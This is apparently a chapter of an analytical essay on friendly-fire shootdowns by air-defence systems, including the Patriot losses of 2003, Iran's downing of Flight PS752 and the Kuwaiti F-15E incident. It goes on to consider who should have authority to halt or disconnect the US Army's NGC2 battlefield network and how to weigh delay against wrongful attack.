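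The battery that hit the Tornado could reach its headquarters only by relaying radio messages through another battery, and the Iranian missile crew's message never got through. Even a working link does not guarantee that headquarters will catch a mistake. The soldiers who hit the F/A-18 were in touch with their headquarters, but the staff there also mistakenly believed there was a missile.

### Automatic and semi-automatic fire

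A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches tracks on screens. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, describes its two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

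Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few harmless objects fly there, whereas Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley thinks the apparent success of 1991 made the Army complacent. He also complains that the automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence a decision without stopping it altogether.

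The software classified each track by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answered an IFF query. The crew saw the result as a symbol on a screen but could see little of what other units knew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis warships lacked the links and software to routinely share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone", although people tended to assume that this sharing took place.

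Crews also did not know how often the symbols were wrong. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) found that crew training never covered this. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

### The Tornado

In the 2003 war, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

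At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. An IFF query got no response, and the crew fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors identified by the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. One was the Patriot software's definition of an anti-radiation missile. The definition was very broad because it allowed for the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted it. The board thought a much tighter definition, based on the known threat from Iraq, would have been better.

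Identification failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the crew could not see. Every coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's computer, which the board also counted as a contributory factor. However, the codes would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

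The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no data link and could talk to battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The board believed that with a wider view of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. According to the board, if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They needed only to keep watching, whereas extra time on the Vincennes would have helped only if somebody had used it to ask a question. The pause rule's q was therefore high even without a link to headquarters, because the radar itself would probably have exposed the error. Waiting would still have been dangerous if the missile had been real, since the crew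 were its apparent target.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the aircraft's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board also accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but it criticised the rules as not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The British finding is more useful for preventing another loss, because transponders will continue to fail.

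### Launchers on standby

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to their aircraft so often.

After the Tornado shootdown, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode and could still choose a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. It is unclear who first ordered this. Hawley attributed the idea to crews in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), but later attributed it to commanders who wanted a "second look" before firing.

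On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account of what happened on the ground. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

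The battalion's tactical director, the officer running the air battle from the command centre, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare to fire. But they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The launchers fired two missiles, and White died.

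Reports of Central Command's summary differ on what the order was. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In the summary as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", the battery then fired, and this violated proper procedures. The quoted wording fits Hawley's account better, and it would explain how two missiles could launch without anyone ordering an attack.

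The tactical director in effect held restart authority but did not realise that using it would start an engagement. Standby had blocked only firing, so the software could still complete every earlier step. Lifting the block therefore let an existing decision take effect, although the block was meant to let someone question that decision. It would have been safer to return the launchers to service with the software in semi-automatic mode. The Army later added a similar setting, Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement.

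The two batteries' agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could interfere and create the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist, so one radar could not independently confirm the other's track. According to Central Command's summary, the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley believes that they fired at a false track and that the interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. In either case, checking with a neighbouring Patriot was a poor safeguard. A different kind of sensor, such as a satellite that detects the heat of a launch, would have been better.

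After launch, there was still a chance to abort the missiles in flight. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting them, although Central Command's spokeswoman told reporters that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight. White's father said the missiles hit less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time the tactical director would have had to realise that a launcher had fired, work out that the target was false and order the abort.

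### Nine real missiles

Patriot also worked in 2003. Its batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles killed anyone in the coalition or did any damage.

This was a strong reason not to switch Patriot off after the Tornado. If the nine missiles would have killed more than three people in total, switching Patriot off for the whole war would have caused more deaths than its errors did. In 1991, a single Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. *Machine Failing* traces that failure to a timing error that grew the longer the battery's computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because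 they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Restarting it would have paused the battery briefly and made it more effective.

The Army could have restricted Patriot's self-defence function without switching everything off. American Patriots engaged 11 targets in 2003: ten supposed ballistic missiles, one of which was the false track, and one supposed anti-radiation missile, which was the Tornado. The self-defence function therefore led to only one engagement, and it was a mistake. If the Army had suspended that function, or required a battalion headquarters to approve its use, the Tornado would have survived and Patriot could still have intercepted all nine real missiles. With the function restricted, an anti-radiation missile later in the war might have destroyed a radar and left the troops behind it exposed. That risk has to be weighed against about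 41,000 coalition flights, on any of which an aircraft with a silent transponder might have passed in front of a Patriot.

The number of flights also explains how a system can be very accurate and still be wrong in 18 per cent of its engagements. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 batteries in the field, there were millions of occasions when a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft. If there were two million and the system went wrong once in a million, it would still produce two false targets, against nine real ones. An operator who had watched the screen for weeks without seeing a mistake would have good reason to trust the symbols, but would badly underestimate the chance that a symbol showing a target was false.

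After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, tightened the restriction much further by taking away their authority to fire even in self-defence. Crews now needed specific approval for every engagement, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the delay did no harm, which makes the restriction look safer than it was.

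The Defense Science Board wanted more human control over Patriot, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed Mode 4, which had performed very poorly in many exercises before the war. Hawley doubts that adding a person is enough. He argues that an inadequately trained crew cannot tell when to overrule an automated system, which leaves the system in effect fully automatic. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

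### Flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, in response to the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iranian air defence units around Tehran expected a counter-attack.

One of these units operated a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. The unit belonged to the Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from Iran's regular army (Janes, 2020). The crew had moved to a new position and failed to realign the system with north. Iran's civil aviation organisation put the error at 107 degrees in its *Factual Report* of July 2020 and at 105 degrees in its final report of March 2021.

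The radar could therefore detect an aircraft normally but gave the wrong direction for it. PS752 had taken off from Imam Khomeini International Airport, south-east of the launcher. The 105-degree error changed a south-east bearing of 135 degrees to 240, which is roughly south-west. To the operator, an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport would have looked like an object arriving from the direction of Iraq. Because the fault was a wrong setting, watching the screen for longer would not have revealed it. Somebody had to compare the screen with independent information, for example by checking whether a known departure appeared where it should.

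According to FlightGlobal, the airliner began its take-off run at 6:11 a.m. and the missile crew first fired shortly before 6:15. In less than four minutes, the crew detected the aircraft, took it for a threat and fired. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said three days later that the operator had ten seconds to decide, though he had an obvious interest in making the time seem short. The crew also fired a second missile, so someone had at least a few more seconds to stop.

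Under Iran's procedures, the operator had to contact a coordination centre to verify a target and get approval to fire. He tried to report the object, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020), but communication with the centre failed. He then fired without approval. In its final report, Iran blamed the misalignment, the failed communication, the operator's misidentification of the aircraft and his breach of the launch procedure.

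Iran's military had the flight plan and had cleared PS752 to leave. That information would have saved the aircraft, but nothing suggests that anyone gave it to the launcher's crew.

### Canada's objections

Many of the dead were citizens or residents of Canada, whose government appointed a forensic team to examine the case. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the team accepted that the operator made mistakes but rejected the idea that they explain the loss. An air defence crew normally works as part of a larger structure, and the team argued that an error of 105 degrees should have been obvious to the operator's immediate superiors.

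It also inferred that if Iran's rules required operators to consult the coordination centre to tell hostile targets from civilian ones, this operator had very likely consulted it about flights that left the same airport earlier that morning. All of those flights would have appeared in the wrong place. The Canadian forensic team estimated that the launcher had been in position, and probably operating, for six hours, which was more than enough time for someone to notice the error.

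This is a good argument, but it relies on the procedures Iran described rather than on any record of the calls. FlightGlobal reports that the unit changed its operating mode about four minutes before PS752 began its take-off run. If the crew had been less active until then, they may have asked about few or no earlier flights. Iran could settle the matter by releasing its communications records.

The team also thought that the operator of a Tor-M1 in good condition should be able to tell a large airliner from a cruise missile. The alignment error changed only the aircraft's apparent direction, not its apparent size, so on this view the operator could have caught the mistake without help.

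The remaining criticisms concern what Iran left out. In *Operator Action #1*, a section on the misalignment, the Canadian team says Iran never explained where the coordination centre was or what role it had in the chain of command. In *Command and Control Failures*, the team adds that the centre for civil-military coordination had both civilian radar data and flight information for PS752, but that Iran did not show how the launcher's crew fitted into that network. The team also points out that Iran treated the actions of everyone in the military except the operator as outside the scope of its report. Limiting the report in this way was bound to put most of the blame on him.

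### Leaving the airspace open

Iran could have paused civil flights instead of relying on a missile crew to recognise them. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that it chose to keep the airport open and require military clearance for departures. Hajizadeh said that the Guards had asked for flights to stop and that nobody had acted on the request. If so, the Guards were worried about a mistake but had no authority to stop the flights, which was the simplest way to prevent one.

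Closing the airspace leaves fewer innocent aircraft for a battery to hit while keeping it ready to fire, so the delay falls on passengers and airlines and does not help an attacker. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing an airliner with 176 people on board is an expected loss of about 0.18 lives, and few governments would accept that to spare travellers a night's delay. A closure also makes the crew's judgement easier, since any aircraft that does appear is more likely to be hostile.

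A government planning a surprise attack has a reason to leave its airspace open, because closing it may warn the enemy. Iran could have had that reason before it launched its missiles, but hardly afterwards, and PS752 took off hours after the launch. A sudden closure also does not protect aircraft already in the air, which may have to cross defended areas to land elsewhere.

The clearance system was a reasonable compromise, but it let Iran's military clear PS752 without first making sure that nearby missile crews knew about it. If every battery along the route had needed to acknowledge each flight before take-off, a broken link would have delayed the airliner's departure. This step would not have protected the airliner from a link that failed after take-off, but the missile operator would at least have known to expect an airliner in those few minutes.

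### When the link fails

MDAA, an American group that campaigns for missile defence, calls the loss of the Tornado "categorically different" from that of PS752. It is right in one respect, because the Patriot crew followed rules that allowed an isolated battery to fire in self-defence, while the Iranian operator broke a rule that required approval before firing. But that rule did not prevent the Iranian launch, because the launcher worked without anyone else's consent. The operator believed that a missile was approaching Tehran and had to choose between obeying the rule and stopping the missile.

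Designers could enforce the rule by building a launcher that will not fire without a code from headquarters, but an enemy could then disable the launcher by jamming its radio link. This is the main argument for letting isolated crews fire, and it is serious because the link is most likely to fail during a real attack.

A failed link is stronger evidence of an attack if the link rarely fails at other times. Suppose that one in 100 doubtful tracks is hostile, and that the link is down during half of real attacks but only 5 per cent of the rest of the time. When a doubtful track appears and the link is down, the chance that the track is hostile rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. The crew has reason to worry, but the track is still about ten times more likely to be harmless than hostile. If the link is down because the equipment has not arrived, as with the battery that shot down the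 Tornado, the outage is not evidence of an attack, and the chance stays at 1 per cent.

A hold that lasts until somebody approves the attack prevents a wrongful one even if nobody discovers the error, so q is 1 in the pause rule. If there is a 91 per cent chance that the track is harmless, holding is the better default unless the loss from delay (D) is more than about ten times the loss from a wrongful attack (W). For an aircraft-like track near a working civil airport, W may be 176 lives or more, so D would have to exceed 1,700 lives to justify attacking without approval.

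By contrast, only one of the ten tracks that American Patriots engaged as ballistic missiles in 2003 was false. If 10 per cent is the right rate, holding fire is better only when W is more than nine times D. One Scud killed 28 people at Dhahran, so on that measure a hold would make sense only if the shot endangered more than about 250 people. A fighter carries only one or two, although a full airliner might carry enough. Ten engagements are too few to establish the rate reliably, and most ballistic missiles kill far fewer than 28 people. Still, the difference between the two kinds of track is large enough to remain even if these numbers are considerably wrong.

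A battery therefore needs different defaults for different targets. A crew that loses its link should be able to keep firing at ballistic missiles, but should hold fire at anything that could be an aircraft unless it has positively identified the object as hostile. The self-defence exception is harder to settle. The crew that shot down the Tornado fired under it, but removing it would bar soldiers from firing at an apparent missile coming towards them. A narrower exception could require the track to match a weapon the enemy actually has, and to keep matching it for as long as the crew can safely wait.

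Weapon Safe would not have solved the problem either. It might well have saved White, because making a launcher ready would not have launched a missile. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the Iranian operator both believed they faced a real threat, and would presumably have consented to a launch.

### Tower 22 and Kuwait

Holding fire on tracks that look like aircraft can also lead to deaths. On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, and killed three US soldiers. American officials first suspected that the defenders had confused it with an American drone returning at about the same time. Other early accounts suggested that it had flown too low for them to detect. Both explanations were preliminary, not findings of the Army's investigation, and they have opposite implications for whether the default should be to fire or hold fire.

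If nobody detected the drone, the crew had no track to fire at, so neither default nor any other rule about firing could have saved the three soldiers. More sensors might have saved them.

If the defenders took the attacking drone for a friendly one, a default of firing at anything not positively identified would probably have saved them, provided that the base had a weapon able to hit it. Mistakenly shooting down an American drone would also have done little harm, since it has no crew. Counting only lives, W is zero and there is no reason to hold fire. But if one returning drone in 100 were really an attacker, the same default would destroy 99 friendly drones for every hostile one, and the base would soon have no drones left to watch for attacks. The base would lose less by making returning drones circle at a safe distance until it had identified them, and firing at any that came closer.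 The delay would then fall on the drone rather than the defenders, as it does on an airliner held on the runway. Neither early explanation involved a lost link to an approving authority, so Tower 22 tests how to treat doubtful tracks more than what an isolated crew should do.

Two years later, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters while Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. The Defense Science Board had warned in 2005 that Patriot would probably face missiles and aircraft at once in future wars, which makes it much harder to set one default for each.

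CENTCOM said on 2 March 2026 that the cause was under investigation. It did not say how many Kuwaiti units had fired, whether they could reach their headquarters, or what their orders were if they could not. If a single unit hit all three aircraft, investigators most need to find out why nobody stopped it after it hit the first.

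## The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control and the power to take a system off the network

Ship captains and missile crews judge tracks on a screen. On the US Army's newest battlefield network, the first person to see a sign of bad data may instead be a security official who monitors how software behaves. That official doesn't see tracks or command weapons, but may still have the power to shut down the system a division is fighting with.

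### One store of data for a division

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's programme to replace its separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with one that shares data across all three. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers: the applications soldiers use, a common data layer that the applications draw on, shared computers that store and process the data, and radios and satellite links that carry it between units. The 4th Infantry Division has been testing a prototype from a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and software, and the 25th has one from Lockheed Martin. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors.

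The Army wants NGC2 mainly for speed. Zach Kramer, who heads Anduril's mission command office, said one aim is to shorten "the time it takes to conduct fires" (Washington Technology, *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, 2025). In July 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called "not moving fast enough" the biggest risk to national security (Terrill, *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*, 2026).

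A common data layer could also fix the mismatched interfaces that the Army acknowledges in its air defence manual. But one false entry can reach every application that reads it. Forty applications may then show the same error about a target, just as three radars do when they rely on one slow clock.

### "Very high risk"

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's chief information office, was also the authorising official for the Anduril prototype. On 5 September 2025 Chiulli signed a memo finding "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Chiulli wrote that an adversary was likely enough to gain "persistent undetectable access" that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk". This assessment covered both the platform and the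 outside applications running on it (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

According to the memo, as quoted by Reuters reporter Stone, the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure.

All three matter to anyone deciding whether to pause the system. If any user can open any data, a single stolen account exposes everything. Without records of what users did, a cautious official has to distrust every entry, and whoever has the authority to restart the system cannot show that the remaining data are sound. Unchecked outside software adds more possible sources of the trouble.

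Chiulli was describing what an intruder could do, not an actual intrusion. The memo also cited "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" as a cause.

### What the Army fixed

The memo became public on 1 October 2025, less than four weeks after Chiulli signed it. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that by then the Army had worked with the developer to triage and mitigate the vulnerabilities (Collins, 2025). Anduril called the findings "an outdated snapshot". Palantir, a data-software company on Anduril's team, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, a statement that does not cover the other companies' software. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, an aggregator's summary and a weak source, adds that Garciga said most problems took days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work.

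The rating did not halt the programme. The 4th Infantry Division held its first Ivy Sting exercise with the prototype in late September, only weeks after the memo. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a draft defence bill in Congress would withhold half of NGC2's funds until lawmakers had enough proof that it worked.

Everyone who vouched for the fixes had a stake in the prototype, so later tests are better evidence. GAO reports that the Army's test command found progress in all four layers at an exercise in early 2026, but that no one had tested the communications links at full capacity. The command left a review of system vulnerabilities to later events.

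In July 2026 the Army tried NGC2 at Fort Irwin, California, in a ten-day event with about 10,000 participants. An officer told Axios that during recent testing, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators worked out whether someone had compromised it. This is the best public evidence that the Army has fixed at least part of what Chiulli found, because the tools need some record of behaviour to detect anything odd. Army Cyber Command has also assessed NGC2's defences over the past year and passed its findings to the developers. That process is reassuring, but outsiders still cannot tell how many weaknesses remain.

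The Army had similar trouble with an earlier battlefield network, WIN-T. Pentagon testers kept finding vulnerabilities in it and warned that its connections to other systems put the whole defence network at risk (Fortune, 2016). In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that between 2012 and 2017 testers had found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all weapon systems under development. One two-person team needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control. On another system, the intrusion alarm worked but showed red so often that operators had stopped paying attention.

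Those findings predate NGC2, so they do not show its current state. GAO's August 2026 report examined cost and schedule rather than security. The auditors found no detailed timetable for the Army's goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, and no estimate of the whole effort's lifetime cost.

Meanwhile, the Army is expanding the system. III Armored Corps began receiving it in September 2026 and is the first unit to give up an older network for it under the Army's new fielding process (DefenseScoop, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). In October, the Army gave nine companies $93.6 million in contracts to build applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026), each of which will also need to be checked.

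### Who can take it off the network

Four kinds of official can stop all or part of a system like this. The speeds below are estimates because the Army memos that define these roles set no deadline for an emergency stop.

| Who | What they can order | How fast | What they know about operations that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising official | Refusal, withdrawal or limits on permission to operate | Days or weeks with a full review, sooner in an emergency | The system's purpose, but seldom who is relying on it at that moment |
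| Programme manager | A fix, or removal of an application | Hours to weeks, depending on the contractor | What the software does, but not the unit's plans |
| Unit commander | A switch to other means, and a halt to attacks | Seconds to minutes | More than anyone else |
| Cyber Command and its Army delegates | Defensive action across military networks, including disconnection | Seconds if automatic, hours or days for an order to every unit | Traffic and connections, but not the battle |

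Permission to operate is a formal decision to accept a system's security risk. The U.S. Army's *Updated Amplifying Guidance for Army Authorizing Officials* (2025) allows only an authorising official to make that decision, and the official must be a general, a senior civilian or someone of equivalent rank. A system needs separate permission to connect to the Army's network. The network official who grants it must balance the security risk against the risk to the mission if the system stays off the network. This is close to the pause rule because one person must consider both kinds of loss, but the network official still has to learn about the mission from someone else.

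If a high or very high risk remains after a system's owner has tried to reduce it, Army Cyber Command reviews it. A three-star-level council, co-chaired by the chief information officer and the Army's operations chief, then makes a recommendation. This procedure is better suited to purchasing decisions than to an urgent response to an intrusion.

It is easy to refuse a system permission to operate when little depends on it. The U.S. Army's *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Systems*, issued in August 2025, targets financial systems that fail cyber audits. Late accounts are a nuisance, but soldiers may die if a division loses its air picture.

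Programme managers know the software best, but NGC2 has a different manager for each layer. If a faulty application writes bad data into the shared store, at least two of them have to act. They may also need the contractor, whose control of its own software is a separate source of delay.

US Cyber Command has the broadest authority. The defence secretary created Directive Authority for Cyberspace Operations, which covers the defence of all the department's networks. Cyber Command has delegated it to Army Cyber Command, which has delegated it to the Army's network command, NETCOM. Authorising officials must obey orders issued under it, so a system with permission to operate can still be cut off. Army units can raise operational objections with a strategy board, but the guidance sets no deadline for that board either.

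An order to every unit takes full effect only when the slowest one has carried it out. In January and February 2024, the software company Ivanti disclosed five serious flaws in products that let people connect to networks remotely. The headquarters that then defended Pentagon networks for Cyber Command responded, and the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) later audited whether the department's components had done what the rules required. The US civilian cyber agency gave civilian departments about two days to disconnect the same products, which is fast for a government but longer than many battles last.

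### The intruder and the battle

The security official sees the intrusion and the commander sees the battle, but neither sees both. Suppose a monitoring centre finds an intruder in the application that supplies a division's aircraft tracks, and estimates a 30 per cent chance that the intruder has altered them. W, the loss from a wrongful attack, is 90 as before, and taking the whole system offline for ten minutes would certainly expose any error. If the data are sound, those ten minutes cause a loss of 10 units on a quiet night but 200 during a drone attack. Isolating only the affected application causes a tenth of that loss.

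| Choice | Expected loss, quiet night | Expected loss, drone attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything running | 27 | 27 |
| Disconnect the whole system | 7 | 140 |
| Isolate the application | 0.7 | 14 |

The security official knows there is a 30 per cent chance of bad data but may assume a quiet night. If this official acted alone during the drone attack, they would disconnect the system and raise the expected loss from 27 to 140. The commander knows about the drones but, if nobody has mentioned the intruder, may put the chance of bad data at 2 per cent. The commander would therefore keep the system running on a quiet night, even though disconnecting it would cut the expected loss by 20.

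The numbers are invented, and they leave out spying. An intruder who reads the tracks without changing them may be telling the enemy where every unit is. In that case, staying connected does harm even if every track is accurate.

The U.S. Army's *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves*, a memo of 31 July 2025, makes corps commanders the authorising officials for their own networks, so the same person commands the corps and authorises its networks. Garciga argued that the decision should not lie with a headquarters "disconnected from that fight" (Breaking Defense, *Army giving corps commanders more cyber terrain powers*). He admitted that the change made a lot of people uncomfortable.

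The corps commander's authority to accept risk helps, but it has limits. The commander cannot accept risk beyond the corps's own firewall, and a serious intrusion is likely to cross that firewall because NGC2 is built to share data widely. Units must also still go back to headquarters about some critical vulnerabilities. The commander cannot delegate the decision to the designated representative who handles day-to-day security, so a decision at night may require waking a three-star general. A commander who badly needs the system is also not the most neutral judge of whether it is safe.

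### Isolating an application, and other remedies

Isolating one application is the best choice in both columns of the table, so the two officials can agree on it without first agreeing on how bad the battle is. The July 2026 quarantine suggests that the Army can do this. The Army's 2024 guidance, *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate*, also calls for automated responses that officials have approved in advance.

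Quarantining an application has two weaknesses. First, as with cutting a data link, it does not remove the tracks already sent, and officials need records of where each entry came from to find the bad ones. Second, some alarms will be false. If each of 40 applications triggers a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, a ten-day operation will have about ten false quarantines. An enemy could provoke more. The officer who described the quarantine to Axios did not say whether the application turned out to be compromised.

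The commander's knowledge can also inform advance approval. Before a battle, the commander could list the applications that must not be quarantined automatically during an attack because crews need them to defend themselves. An alarm about any of these would go to a person. The list would have to be short, since an intruder would naturally target the applications on it.

A conditional permission lets a risky system run but limits what it may do. The Army already uses one for trials. The U.S. Army's *Amplifying Guidance for an Interim Authorization to Test* (2024) lets a network official add conditions for a particular part of the network. For example, a prototype like the one Chiulli assessed could run in exercises but not send targets to loaded weapons. This works well while the system is on trial. Once a corps has given up its old network, a condition such as "not for live targeting" may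 leave it with no means of targeting, and officials will be under pressure to drop the condition.

Rehearsed fallbacks reduce the harm from every kind of stop. At Fort Irwin, some soldiers lost access to parts of NGC2 because of connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps beside their new tablets because they were still learning to use them. The Army should not rush to remove the whiteboards. A board updated every few minutes is accurate enough to help a unit avoid shelling a friendly battalion's sector, though not to help it hit a moving vehicle. Once a unit's old network is gone, its D will be much higher if it has practised only with NGC2 than if it still trains for a day without it.

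The security official and the commander need to decide jointly on any wider disconnection and limit how long it lasts. In the example, if the check finishes in time, disconnecting everything is worthwhile for up to about 39 minutes on a quiet night, but for less than two minutes during the drone attack. A sensible rule would let the security official isolate one application immediately and tell the commander. Disconnecting everything would require the commander's agreement, or would lapse after a limit that both had set beforehand. If nobody answers, the application should stay isolated and the wider disconnection should end, because otherwise an enemy who can jam the commander's radio could keep the whole division offline.

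The rule would still fail if the intruder had reached many applications at once. Then only a full disconnection would protect the data, and two minutes would be far too short to check the applications.

### The counter-drone memo of September 2026

Pentagon leaders have been more concerned about officials who are slow to approve systems. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on approving counter-drone systems, which detect drones or bring them down. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reproduced by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, approval authorities are to treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who refuses a request must send written reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an authority has not acted within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's office.

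The memo also speeds up permission to operate. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that several offices, including Cyber Command, are to help build a single process to approve systems that have already passed tests in days or weeks instead of months. Officials must use relevant approvals that another service or agency has already given. According to ExecutiveGov, when tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues.

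All of this concerns approval before a system enters service. The Pentagon said the memo does not change the rules on operational use, and its announcement does not require an officer to write down reasons before halting a system in combat.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, found that it removed references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser instead. Officials must still record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction".

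There is a good case for that burden. Reviewers may be blamed for approving a bad system but rarely for delaying a good one, even if a drone gets through in the meantime. Reported drone incursions over US bases rose from 230 to about 420 in a year, according to Breaking Defense (2026). At the later rate, about 35 would occur during the 30 days of silence that the memo allows, although most would probably be harmless. The DoD Office of Inspector General also stressed urgency in the title of its January 2026 warning, *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The 30-day rule is also fairly mild, because silence escalates the request rather than counting as consent.

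One argument against the changes is that refusing approval now takes more paperwork than granting it. A reviewer who refuses must send a signed explanation to the body responsible for getting counter-drone systems into use, and a tired reviewer may find it easier to approve. Sharing approvals can also spread mistakes. A radar that was safe on one base's isolated network may not be safe on another base's network, where it feeds data to weapons. Chiulli had complained a year earlier of a rush without oversight, and faster approvals will not make one less likely.

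Counter-drone weapons can also do harm when they work as designed. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion article, describes how US border personnel fired a Pentagon laser from Fort Bliss in Texas in February 2026 at party balloons they had mistaken for cartel drones. Nobody had coordinated the firing with the Federal Aviation Administration, which temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. The September memo would not have changed the decision to fire, but quicker approvals will give more people access to such weapons. In November, federal agencies signed an agreement to counter drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

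On balance, the reversal makes sense for systems that have passed realistic tests, provided that officials can withdraw an interim approval as easily as they granted it. Requiring written reasons for approvals too would be better still. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), which began in April, may show how carefully the services test what they field.

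It would be a mistake to impose the same burden on a stop during operations. A security official who has found an intruder should not have to draft a justification while false tracks spread, and can explain the decision afterwards. Even without that requirement, an official who has spent a year recording every refusal as a "risk of inaction" may hesitate to disconnect a system that a commander wants to keep.

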